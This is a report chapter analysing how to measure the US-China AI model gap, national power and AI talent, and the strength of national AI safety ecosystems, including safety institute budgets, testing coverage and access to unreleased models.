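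In public arguments, people often answer one kind of claim with a metric suited to another. In the Davos dispute, the IMF's index measured readiness to adopt AI, and India's minister replied with a ranking of AI activity. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American frontier developers with dozens of strong Chinese ones. Having many strong developers matters for the second and third claims, because it makes China less dependent on any one company and probably keeps prices down, but it has little bearing on who has the best model today.

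### The gap that "effectively closed"

The 2026 AI Index says in its highlights that the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed". Stanford HAI bases this on Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026, the top American model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 1,503, and the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, scored 1,464. The difference is 39 points, or 2.7% of the Chinese score.

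The percentage means little, because Arena scores have no real zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, the models would be no different, but the gap would shrink to 1.6%. If it subtracted 1,000, the gap would grow to 8.4%. The difference in points would stay the same, and the standard formula for ratings of this type (called Elo ratings, after the inventor of the chess version) turns it into a share of wins:

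expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Here D is the leader's advantage in points, and a tie counts as half a win. When D is 39, the result is 0.556, so voters should prefer the American model in about 56% of comparisons. The table applies the same formula to other gaps in the chapter. People can use a "closed" model only through its developer's service or partners, while anyone can download an "open-weight" model.

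| Comparison on Arena | Gap in points | Gap in percent | Leader's expected wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best closed and best open-weight model, May 2023 | 174 | 15.2% | 73% |
| Best closed and best open-weight model, March 2026 | 49 | 3.4% | 57% |
| Best American and best Chinese model, March 2026 | 39 | 2.7% | 56% |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models, March 2026 | 22 | 1.5% | 53% |
| Best American and best Chinese model, February 2025 | 5 | 0.4% | 51% |

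When the gap was 15%, the leader won almost three comparisons out of four, a bigger lead than the percentage suggests. At a 56% win rate, the gap is more or less "effectively closed" for someone choosing a chatbot for everyday questions. But the gap between the countries grew from 5 points in February 2025 to 39 in March 2026, so the phrase fits the earlier date better. The gap is now nearly twice the 22 points that separate the best models of Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI.

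Stanford HAI's own figures offer weak support for its claim that American and Chinese models have "traded places" at the top several times since early 2025. In those figures, DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that came closest to the lead, scored 1,400 points against 1,405 for OpenAI's o1. Stanford HAI also describes the same chart on its website as showing American models ahead throughout.

Arena also measures only what its voters notice. If both models answer an easy question well, the vote is nearly random, even if one model is much better at hard problems. According to work by Singh and colleagues, cited in the Stanford chapter, developers may also be able to test several versions of a model before one appears on the public list, and training on Arena-style conversations improves results on Arena-style tests. Developers in either country could benefit from this, so the 39-point figure is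 less certain, but we can't tell whether it is too high or too low.

Other percentages are no easier to interpret. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, put the gap at 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, after an average of 10–15% over the previous 12 months. Those 12 months include March, when Stanford's figure was 2.7%. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a record low of around 3%. The switch from Stanford's test to Bloomberg's could entirely account for the apparent doubling of the gap between March and June. The gap then appears to halve between Bloomberg's June figure and China Daily's in October.

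### The lag in months

A lag in months is a better summary, because time has a real zero. The most useful data for this come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines dozens of benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. The zero is as arbitrary as Arena's, but a gap in points can still be converted into time if the frontier rises at a steady pace:

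lag in months = 12 × gap in points / points gained per year

Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At the end of 2025, the highest score in its comparison of the two countries was 154.0, for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro (which the database credits to both the United States and the United Kingdom). The best Chinese score was 145.3, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. At 14 points a year, the 8.7-point gap equals about seven and a half months of progress.

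This is close to Epoch AI's own estimate that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The uncertainty is large for single models. Qwen3-Max's interval runs from 139.8 to 153.2, so its lag could be anywhere from less than a month to a year, even if Gemini's score were exact. However, two other Chinese models with narrower intervals scored almost the same, which makes the extremes unlikely.

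The answer also depends on how one measures a lag when progress comes in jumps. DeepSeek-R1 came out on 20 January 2025 with 139.3 points. The American frontier had been at 136.6 since o1-mini in September 2024, and it jumped to 142.7 with o1 on 17 December, so no American frontier model had quite the same score as R1. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes three ways to deal with this:

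- Counting from the American model just below R1 gives four months, which is too long.
- Counting from the one just above gives one month, which is too short.
- Drawing a line through the frontier models gives about three months, if the line simply connects these two.

scaling01 prefers the third method, and it is hard to see a good argument for either of the others. (The R1 and o1 scores come from two versions of the index, which differ by a few tenths of a point.)

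Epoch's newest lag estimate, from May 2026, compares open-weight models with closed ones, not China with the United States. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average gap of four months and eight points since January, compared with three months in a similar analysis the previous October. This is a rough guide to China's position, because the best open-weight models have mostly been Chinese, but Chinese developers also have closed models that may be better. At 14 points a year, an eight-point gap would equal a lag of almost seven months, so either the frontier was rising faster than that in early 2026 or jumps in the scores made the direct estimate of four months too short.

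Such estimates changed quickly in the second half of 2026. In July, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, prompting the headline of Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). K3 beat the best American models in Arena's test of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), but still trailed two of them, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in Artificial Analysis's broader ranking. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, nonetheless wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, was more cautious about K3 and put the remaining lag at about four months.

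Chinese developers then released no flagship model for two months, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released new ones. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out on 24 October and ranked fourth in the world on the Artificial Analysis index. 佘 reported that it would cut the gap between the best open-weight and closed models from 12 points to 3. By 4 December, it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), because newer American models had raised the top of the index. The measured lag is always shortest just after a Chinese release.

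EconoTimes also reports that K3.1 Pro took 93 days to reach the level of an American closed model. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that Chinese models could lag by up to nine months as export controls and the crackdown on distillation take effect. The United States therefore still has the best released models in early December 2026, probably by three to nine months. If the systems American developers are holding back are stronger than those Chinese developers are holding back, the real lead is longer.

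### Beckley's correction for population

Scholars of international relations have argued for decades about how to count a populous country's resources. One of their standard measures is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which averages a country's shares of the world's population, urban population, steel production, energy use, soldiers and military spending. The Carnegie Endowment's *Methods of National Power Analysis* cites it as an example of the proxies the field uses to explain how major powers behave. All six components are based on totals rather than per-person figures, and the index has put China ahead of the United States since the 1990s.

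"The Power of Nations: Measuring What Matters" (2018), by the political scientist Michael Beckley, criticizes the use of totals. Totals count what a country has without deducting the cost of feeding, policing and protecting its people. A billion poor farmers produce a great deal but eat most of it, so their government has little left for a navy. Beckley wanted to measure net resources instead. In his book *Unrivaled*, he describes this as a balance sheet of assets and liabilities.

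Nobody has data for a full balance sheet going back two centuries, so he used a proxy:

power = GDP × GDP per person = GDP² / N

where N is the population. GDP stands for the size of a country's resources and GDP per person for how efficiently it uses them, which ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled* describes as a proxy for military efficiency. If two countries have the same GDP, the one with half the population scores twice as high. If a country doubles both its population and its GDP, its score doubles. So the measure still rewards size, unlike GDP per person alone.

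With World Bank figures for 2024, before rounding, and the United States set to 100, the eight countries score as follows.

| Country | GDP | GDP × GDP per person |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 100 | 100 |
| China | 64 | 10 |
| India | 13 | 0.4 |
| United Kingdom | 12 | 7.7 |
| South Korea | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| Switzerland | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Singapore | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| United Arab Emirates | 1.9 | 1.1 |

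Beckley tested the measure in three ways. First, he examined long rivalries in which one side had more resources in total and the other had more per person: Britain and China, Japan and China, Germany and Russia, and the United States and the Soviet Union. In each, the side with more net resources generally prevailed. Second, he found that his measure predicted the winners of wars and disputes involving great powers over the past 200 years more accurately than GDP or CINC. Third, he reran recent studies from leading journals with his measure in place of the usual one, and in most of them the statistical model fitted the data better.

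The first test uses well-chosen cases, because the rival measures give different results for them. But it has only four cases, and China is the loser in two. The second test covers many more events, but a few countries appear in it repeatedly, so the events are far from independent.

Reardon (2019), in *H-Diplo/ISSF Article Review 122*, discusses the limits of the data and of the proxy. Estimates of China's GDP in 1850, for instance, are reconstructions with wide margins of error, which the formula magnifies by squaring GDP. Squaring also magnifies the effect of the choice of exchange rate. At purchasing power parity, China's GDP roughly doubles relative to America's, so its score quadruples, from 10 to about 40.

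Another objection is that low income per person helps a government by making soldiers and shipyard workers cheaper to employ. A country with a low average income can also have a large rich population alongside a larger poor one. China has hundreds of millions of people in prosperous cities, and poverty in distant villages doesn't make engineers in Shenzhen less productive.

India's results are the clearest sign that the formula can overcorrect. India has nuclear weapons and one of the world's largest armies, but it scores a fifth as much as Singapore and less than half as much as the United Arab Emirates. Beckley designed the formula for great powers, and it seems to be unreliable when countries' sizes and incomes differ this much.

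*Back to Bipolarity* (Lind 2024) instead judges today's countries by the capabilities of earlier great powers. Lind concludes that China is a superpower on most dimensions, that India and Russia are not even great powers, and that a country doesn't need parity with the leader to be a dangerous rival. So even if China really had a tenth of America's net power, none of these scores would show that the United States could ignore it.

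Using Beckley's measure doesn't necessarily lead to his conclusion either. Drezner recounts in *It Is a Bipolar World Whether Folks Like It or Not* that Emma Ashford and Evan Cooper used it as one of seven measures and concluded from the whole set that power is spreading to China and other countries.

### The same formula for AI researchers

Beckley's formula can combine a total with a rate for anything countable. For Zeki's top AI authors and inventors, it would multiply their number by their number per 100,000 people. The scores in the table are again scaled so that the United States equals 100.

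| Country | Total | Total × rate |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 100 | 100 |
| India | 23 | 1.2 |
| United Kingdom | 16 | 12 |
| Switzerland | 4.5 | 7.7 |
| Singapore | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| South Korea | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| United Arab Emirates | 1.4 | 0.6 |

India falls from second to fifth. China is missing from Zeki's data, but it would need about 221,000 authors and inventors to match the American total, 914,000 to match the rate, and 449,000 to match the product of the two. The product is tempting for anyone who dislikes the other two measures because it is a compromise between them.

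A score that deducts for population is a poor measure of a country's ability to do AI research. Beckley makes the deduction because people consume part of what their country produces, but India's farmers and shopkeepers don't reduce its ability to do research. If half of the Indians who don't do AI research moved abroad, India's score would double even though its laboratories had not changed.

A high rate might go along with things that do help researchers, such as well-funded universities and easy access to chips. If so, it would be better to measure research budgets and chips directly.

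### Ding's case for diffusion

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that being first to invent a general-purpose technology matters less than using it widely. Such technologies, like electricity and computers, can improve work in almost every industry. In the older "leading sector" theory, a country rises by dominating a few new industries while profits are high. Ding thinks the larger gains come decades later, to the country that spreads the technology through its whole economy.

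Ding compares the two theories in three industrial revolutions. In the first, in Britain, the spread of machinery relied on a broad supply of skilled mechanics. In the late 19th century, Germany led the new chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which American firms adopted across many industries, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s, many people expected Japan to overtake the United States because it led in consumer electronics and important parts of the semiconductor industry. It didn't, and Ding points to American firms' much wider adoption of computers.

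If Ding is right, a few months' lead on a leaderboard has little to do with which economy gains most from AI. The better measures are the share of firms that have changed how they work because of AI and the number of engineers who can adapt it to a hospital or a factory. Microsoft's adoption rates are a start, but they count asking a chatbot for a recipe as adoption. They also probably don't measure the right kind of spread, since the United Arab Emirates can lead in chatbot use and still have few industries to transform.

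Three revolutions are too few to separate the effect of diffusion from other causes. The United States also had a huge domestic market in the 1890s, and Japan's property crash hurt it in the 1990s. Still, the Japanese case is a useful warning, because anyone who ranked countries by their leading electronics firms in the 1980s would have made the wrong forecast.

### Why a frontier lead might be decisive

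The opposing view is that advanced AI, unlike electricity, could speed up its own improvement. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let one project dominate the world. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that once AI systems can do AI research, even a lead of months could bring overwhelming military superiority.

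The value of a fixed lead in months depends on how fast capabilities are improving. A seven-month lead makes the leader about 1.5 times as capable as the follower if the relevant capability doubles every year, but 128 times as capable if it doubles every month.

Population would hardly matter in that case, because the researchers would be copies of a model and their number would depend on how many chips the country had to run them. The large supply of ordinary engineers in Ding's argument would lose much of its value for the same reason. The measures to watch would be total compute and the lag between countries' best models, including unreleased ones.

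Whether this could happen depends on whether research by AI systems would accelerate that much. Even with a million more digital researchers, experiments would still take computing time, and new weapons or medicines would still need factories and tests. It also depends on how long a leader could keep its methods secret. Chinese developers have repeatedly come within a few months of the American frontier, partly through distillation and published research. If the leader stopped releasing its best models, distillation would become much harder, but a rival could still steal the model or attack the data centres it runs on.

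The lags so far can't settle the disagreement. They didn't widen steadily between 2023 and 2026, which is what one would expect if Ding is right that a frontier lead is temporary. But Bostrom and Aschenbrenner would expect the same until AI systems do most of the research themselves.

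## Measuring the strength of a national AI safety ecosystem

A **national safety ecosystem** consists of the people, institutions, money, access and legal powers that a country uses to study and reduce risks from AI. A country can lead the world in notable models, chips and users and still have few people who can tell whether its newest model is dangerous. The best-documented part of the ecosystem is government funding for testing institutes. Britain spends about eight times as much on its institute as the United States does, and 40 to 390 times as much after normalization, although nearly all the leading developers outside China are American.

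The other parts are harder to measure.

| Component | Available data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | Unofficial counts of the whole field | No reliable figures by country |
| Safety papers | Article databases that software sorts by topic | "Safety" has no agreed boundary |
| Public institutes' budgets | Government accounts | Good for Britain and the United States, poor for most others |
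| Public institutes' staff | The institutes' own websites | No common definition of technical staff |
| Access to models before release | Announcements by institutes and developers | The terms are mostly confidential |
| Legal powers | Texts of laws | A government may never use a power it has |
| Incident reporting | Databases of news stories, plus reports that some laws require | More reports can mean better reporting |

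Incident counts are the most misleading of these measures. If one country records 50 AI incidents in a year and another records five, the first may have a higher accident rate, more AI use or more journalists reporting incidents. Dividing by the number of AI users would correct only for the difference in use. Aviation regulators want pilots to report near misses, and a sudden fall in reports would worry them because pilots might have stopped reporting. AI has no comparable reporting system covering many countries, so incident counts can't yet support any ranking.

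### Safety researchers and safety papers

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 1,100 people worldwide worked full time on AI safety in 2025, some 600 of them on technical research and the rest on policy and other non-technical work. Zeki, a talent-tracking company, counts 658,000 top AI authors and inventors outside China, or about 600 for every safety worker. The true ratio is probably less extreme, because McAleese's method starts from organizations that work on safety and can easily miss a professor who spends two days a week on it. He doesn't break the total down by country. Per-person national rates would be unreliable with so small a count anyway, since a single institute with 50 researchers could move a country of Singapore's size to the top of the ranking.

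Papers offer larger numbers. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, used a program to pick out safety research and found that it made up about 2% of AI articles from 2017 to 2022. About 40% of the safety articles had American authors and 12% had Chinese ones. To get safety's share of each country's own AI papers, one can use

safety share in a country = world safety share × (country's share of safety papers / country's share of AI papers)

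Stanford's 2024 data attributes 7.3% of all AI papers to the United States and 17.8% to China. Based on these shares, an American AI paper is about eight times as likely as a Chinese one to be about safety. The ratio is closer to six with the previous year's American share, which was about three points higher. These calculations mix two databases and different years, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size. They also don't account for safety work that Chinese researchers publish only in Chinese, which the program may well miss.

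A high safety share, the percentage of a country's AI papers that are about safety, does not necessarily mean that the country contributes more to AI safety. Suppose two invented countries, Norland and Quill, publish 20,000 and 3,000 AI papers, of which 400 (2%) and 150 (5%) are about safety. Quill's researchers give more of their attention to safety, but Norland's produce far more safety research, which anyone in the world can read. Quill could also double its share to 10% by losing half of its AI papers, all of them on other subjects. That would not make anyone in Quill safer unless the lost papers had been making AI more dangerous.

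The ratio of safety to capability work is also hard to measure because some research belongs to both categories. Training models on human feedback began largely as a safety technique and later helped make chatbots good enough to sell. A laboratory could defensibly count the same team as safety staff in one document and product staff in another.

### What the indices count

In Stanford's 2024 ranking, the Responsible AI pillar has a weight of 2 out of 35, or 5.7% of the score, the same as the number of supercomputers in a country. Each of the pillar's six indicators counts the papers on responsible AI submitted to a different conference. The pillar doesn't cover government testing, company practice or legal powers.

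"Responsible AI" here includes privacy, fairness, explainability and data governance as well as security and safety. A paper on bias in loan decisions therefore counts as much toward a country's result as one on detecting deceptive models. Counting them together doesn't measure whether the country could handle a dangerous system. When a government institute publishes a model test on its own website, the test doesn't count at all.

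Fattorini and colleagues write that the submissions are not meant to fully represent responsible AI in a country, and that the pillar misses, for example, companies putting responsible AI principles into practice. They considered the subject relatively important but gave it a low weight because its data is patchy. They kept the pillar partly to encourage researchers to develop better measures.

The low weight limits how much a poor measure of safety can distort the ranking, but it also means that safety can hardly affect the ranking. The United States led China by 30 points for 2023, so it would still have ranked first by a wide margin with a zero for Responsible AI. Users can raise the pillar's weight to 10, which would increase its share of the index to 23%. However, this would make conference papers count for much more, and they don't measure safety well.

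The Global Index on Responsible AI is one of two other indices that look more promising because they focus entirely on governance. It covers 138 countries and jurisdictions, and its 19 themes fall under human rights, responsible AI governance and responsible AI capacities. One theme is safety, accuracy and reliability, while others include gender equality, children's rights, labour protection and cultural diversity. Puerta Pereira notes that the index measures stated commitments and policies, not how AI is deployed, and that scores depend on the self-reported data available. A government could therefore score well with a well-written framework even if it had nobody to enforce it.

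The 2025 edition of the AGILE Index, from Yi Zeng and colleagues in Beijing, scores 40 countries on 43 indicators in four pillars: the level of AI development, the environment for governance, the instruments of governance and their effectiveness. Its guiding principle is that a country's governance should match its level of AI development. This is a sensible standard, and in effect it makes development the denominator. But development is also one of the four pillars, so a country can raise its score on that pillar by building more AI, regardless of what it does about the risks.

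| | Stanford's Responsible AI pillar | Global Index on Responsible AI | AGILE Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 36 | 138 | 40 |
| Indicators | 6 | 19 | 43 |
| Mainly counts | Conference papers | Policies, commitments and related activity | AI development and governance |
| Could rise without any new safety work | If researchers relabel their papers | If a government publishes a framework | If a country's AI industry grows |

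The Global Index is suited to comparing rights and public policy across many countries, including poor ones that other rankings leave out. AGILE comes closer to measuring whether oversight keeps up with industry. Neither shows how many frontier models a government tested last year, or what it could have done about a bad result.

### Two institutes and their budgets

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart do work that is similar enough to compare. The American body was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

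The British institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025), planned £66 million for it in the year to March 2026, followed by £60 million a year until 2030. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million without specifying over how many years (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026), so the comparison below uses £60 million. That is $80.5 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converts the £120 million to $161 million.

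The American center gets $10 million a year. Even that is a ceiling, because the congressional statement that Federal Budget IQ quotes provides "up to" that amount. (The budget office of the center's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses a slightly higher base of $11.0 million.)

The denominators are the population and private AI investment figures from earlier sections. The table counts OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's xAI as frontier developers in the United States and Google DeepMind as one in Britain, so Google counts in both countries.

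| Measure | United Kingdom | United States | UK relative to US | US budget needed to match the UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total per year | $80.5 million | $10 million | 8 | $81 million |
| Per resident | $1.17 | $0.03 | 40 | $400 million |
| Per frontier developer hosted | $80.5 million | $2 million | 40 | $400 million |
| Per $1 billion of private AI investment in 2025 | $13.6 million | $35,000 | 390 | $3.9 billion |

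Britain leads in every row, so normalization changes the size of its lead but not the order. If Google DeepMind counted only as American, Britain would host no frontier developer and the third row would have no British figure. The number of frontier developers is not a very good denominator, because one company's ownership can reduce it to zero.

Some verdicts do reverse when the comparison changes slightly:

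- **A third country.** Singapore's safety institute grew out of a research centre that the government launched in 2022 with S$50 million. If that money lasts five years, it comes to roughly US$7.7 million a year. The United States is ahead of Singapore in total, but Singapore spends about $1.28 per resident, more than 40 times the American rate and slightly more than Britain.
- **Growth over time.** The US administration has asked for $28.0 million for the center in fiscal 2027, up from $11.0 million, as Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, explain. That looks like a huge increase. But American private AI investment grew 2.6-fold in 2025 alone, so relative to investment, the new budget would not even make up for that one year. Nor did the center have the money yet in mid-November, when the bill of the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still a draft.
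- **Private safety research.** The table leaves out what companies spend, and they publish no comparable figures. Suppose each of the five developers spent $50 million a year on safety research and Google's share all counted as British. The totals would be $210 million for the United States and $130.5 million for Britain, so the United States would be ahead. Per resident, Britain would still spend three times as much.

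The $50 million figure is hypothetical, but it is modest compared with OpenAI's 2025 computing bill of $16.3 billion. Whether to include private money depends on what the measure is for. Companies' safety researchers add to the world's knowledge and do some of the best work, but they don't give the public independent oversight, because their employers can overrule them.

The comparison also depends on which public programmes count as safety spending. The same British announcement lists £165 million for biosecurity, £60 million for a cyber defence programme and £70 million for finding software vulnerabilities. Adding these to the institute's £120 million brings the total to £415 million, or about $557 million. The ratio to the American $10 million is then 56 to 1, but the British figure covers an unstated number of years and includes a lot of ordinary security work. Congress reserved at least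 $55 million for AI research and measurement at the American center's parent agency. Comparing that with the British institute's $80.5 million reduces the ratio to about 1.5 to 1, but counts related work only for the United States.

Even the center's budget covers more than safety. Gates and Szakal describe the proposed increase as a way to speed up innovation and the adoption of American AI abroad. The center would also test for cyber, chemical and biological threats, analyse Chinese models and assess the state of AI progress. No published breakdown divides the budget among these tasks.

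### Which denominator?

The argument for dividing safety spending by population is that it shows which countries contribute to shared safety knowledge and which rely on the others. If British researchers find a better way to detect dangerous biological skills in a model, Indian and Swiss regulators can use it too, so each country has a reason to let others pay for the research.

Comparing spending per resident doesn't account for ability to pay. India would have to spend about $1.7 billion a year to match Britain's spending per resident, but about $87 million to match it as a share of GDP. Rich countries usually set their foreign aid and defence targets as a share of national income, and there is no obvious reason to treat AI safety differently. The United States would have to spend about $650 million a year to match Britain as a share of GDP, which is more than it would need to match Britain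 per resident. Population has some use in judging contributions, but GDP is a fairer basis where incomes differ as much as they do between India and Switzerland.

Domestic frontier activity is the natural denominator for judging whether oversight is adequate, because a government has the most influence over companies on its own territory. A country with five giant developers needs a larger inspectorate than a country with one small developer, regardless of population. The American center has $35,000 per billion dollars of private investment, which is alarming, though private investment is a rough proxy for frontier activity because much of it goes to companies that only apply AI. The number of frontier developers is a better proxy, and by that measure the center still has only $2 million per developer.

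A flaw in a Californian model can harm people in Britain, and Britain's institute spends much of its effort on foreign models. Dividing its budget by the number of British developers makes it look better funded than it is, because the denominator leaves out most of its work. If both institutes have to cover the same five companies, Britain's has $16 million per company and the American one has $2 million, the same 8-to-1 ratio as their total budgets.

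### The fixed cost of testing a model

A thorough test of a frontier model needs the same experts, secure computers and weeks of work in Singapore as in the United States. A rate per resident hides this. A better measure is the share of important models that an institute could afford to test:

coverage = budget / (number of models × cost per model), up to a maximum of 100%

Suppose that developers release 20 frontier models a year and that testing each one properly costs $3 million. Both numbers are invented. Testing every model would cost $60 million a year.

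| Country | Budget per resident | Coverage | Cost of full coverage per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | $1.28 | 13% | $10.00 |
| United Kingdom | $1.17 | 100% | $0.87 |
| United States | $0.03 | 17% | $0.18 |

Singapore has the highest rate and the lowest coverage. The United States could test every model for 18 cents per resident, so its low coverage is much harder to excuse than Singapore's.

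The formula is too generous in assuming that institutes spend their whole budget on tests. Britain's AI Security Institute says it also does its own research on solutions and has put more than £15 million into grants. The formula also treats each country as working alone, which is too harsh because small countries can share tests. Four of the eight countries followed here (the United States, Britain, South Korea and Singapore) were founding members of an international network of such institutes in 2024. A country that contributes one excellent team to a joint test may do more good than one that runs its own mediocre programme. Still, at least one member of the network has to reach the minimum, and a partner needs enough expertise to judge the quality of the results.

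### Access and authority

A safety institute can't test an unreleased model if the developer refuses access, however large its budget. Britain's institute tests leading systems before their public release, and it began doing so without any legal power to demand them. If developers withdrew that access, the institute's budget would still be $1.17 per resident, but it would lose most of its ability to warn anyone in advance.

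A 2026 study by the AI Security Institute found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If testers find a dangerous cyber skill in a closed model at its release, governments and companies may therefore have only four to seven months to prepare before a similar skill is available for download. Early access lets testers examine the model before release, which adds weeks to that time. Budget figures don't measure this extra time, which becomes more valuable as the gap shrinks.

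The American government has a stronger formal position because most of the companies are under its jurisdiction, but in practice it relies heavily on their consent. On 29 September 2026, the White House secured a voluntary safety agreement with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Nvidia, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). President Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", but his administration has not explained how it will check that they do it.

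That last point comes from an Associated Press investigation, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which also reports that the American center had no permanent leader in November. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The center had also stopped publishing its research, and by August Congress was asking why. Two former officials told the AP that the administration had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could soften findings to please the industry, while others expect the connection to bring the center more influence and perhaps more money.

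The center's budget stayed the same when it stopped publishing, so a ranking by budget would show no change in a year when the public lost access to its results. The center may have kept testing and passed its findings to the government or the developers, which would protect people to some extent, but outsiders can't tell whether it did.

Its legal basis is also weak. In June, the House science committee advanced a bill to establish the center in law and authorize funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A president would find it harder to abolish or rename a center established by law, but a law that only establishes the center would not necessarily let it demand access to a model or delay a release.

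Access and authority do allow a rough ordering. A government might be able to test a model:

1. only after its release, like any other customer
2. before release, if the developer agrees
3. before release, by legal right
4. before release, with the power to delay or block it

These steps are not on a ratio scale, so nobody should divide them by population. China is hard to place because its rules require many generative AI services to pass a security assessment before public release, which resembles the fourth step. But the assessments deal largely with political content, so they are weak evidence that the authorities can detect a model that helps with a cyberattack. A country's step should therefore appear beside its testing capacity, since a government needs both access to unreleased models and experts who can understand them.

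### Do counts reward volume over quality?

Most of the measures in this section rise with the amount of safety work a country does, regardless of its quality. A hundred papers that each add a small variation to a known test count for more than one paper that reports a new kind of failure. Once governments or universities care about the count, researchers also have a reason to describe ordinary work as safety research. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren and colleagues, found that scores on several popular safety benchmarks correlate strongly with models' general capability. A developer could therefore report progress on such a benchmark after simply training a larger model.

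Weighting papers by citations helps a little, but a confidential test that leads a developer to fix a model gets no citations. Expert reviewers could instead read a sample of each country's work. That would be slower and more subjective, though perhaps not much more subjective than deciding which papers are about safety.

Differences in quality can't plausibly explain the largest funding gaps. For the American center to match the British institute on a budget one eighth the size, it would have to achieve eight times as much per dollar. That is conceivable for a brilliant small team, but less so for one that has lost two directors in a year. Where the gap is small, as between Singapore's $1.28 per resident and Britain's $1.17, quality could easily outweigh it, so the ratio is of little use.

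Another defence of counting, suggested by Fattorini and colleagues' reason for keeping their thin pillar, is that a poor measure may prompt someone to produce a better one. But it may also do harm in the meantime. A ministry that wanted a higher score under the 2024 method would fund conference papers rather than testers, although the testers would probably do more for safety.

The most direct measure of an institute's quality would be the number of serious flaws it found that developers then fixed before release. Developers and institutes keep most of that information confidential, sometimes with good reason, because a description of a flaw can help an attacker. Even if the number were public, it would be hard to interpret, since an institute could find few flaws either because it tests badly or because its reputation has already made developers more careful.
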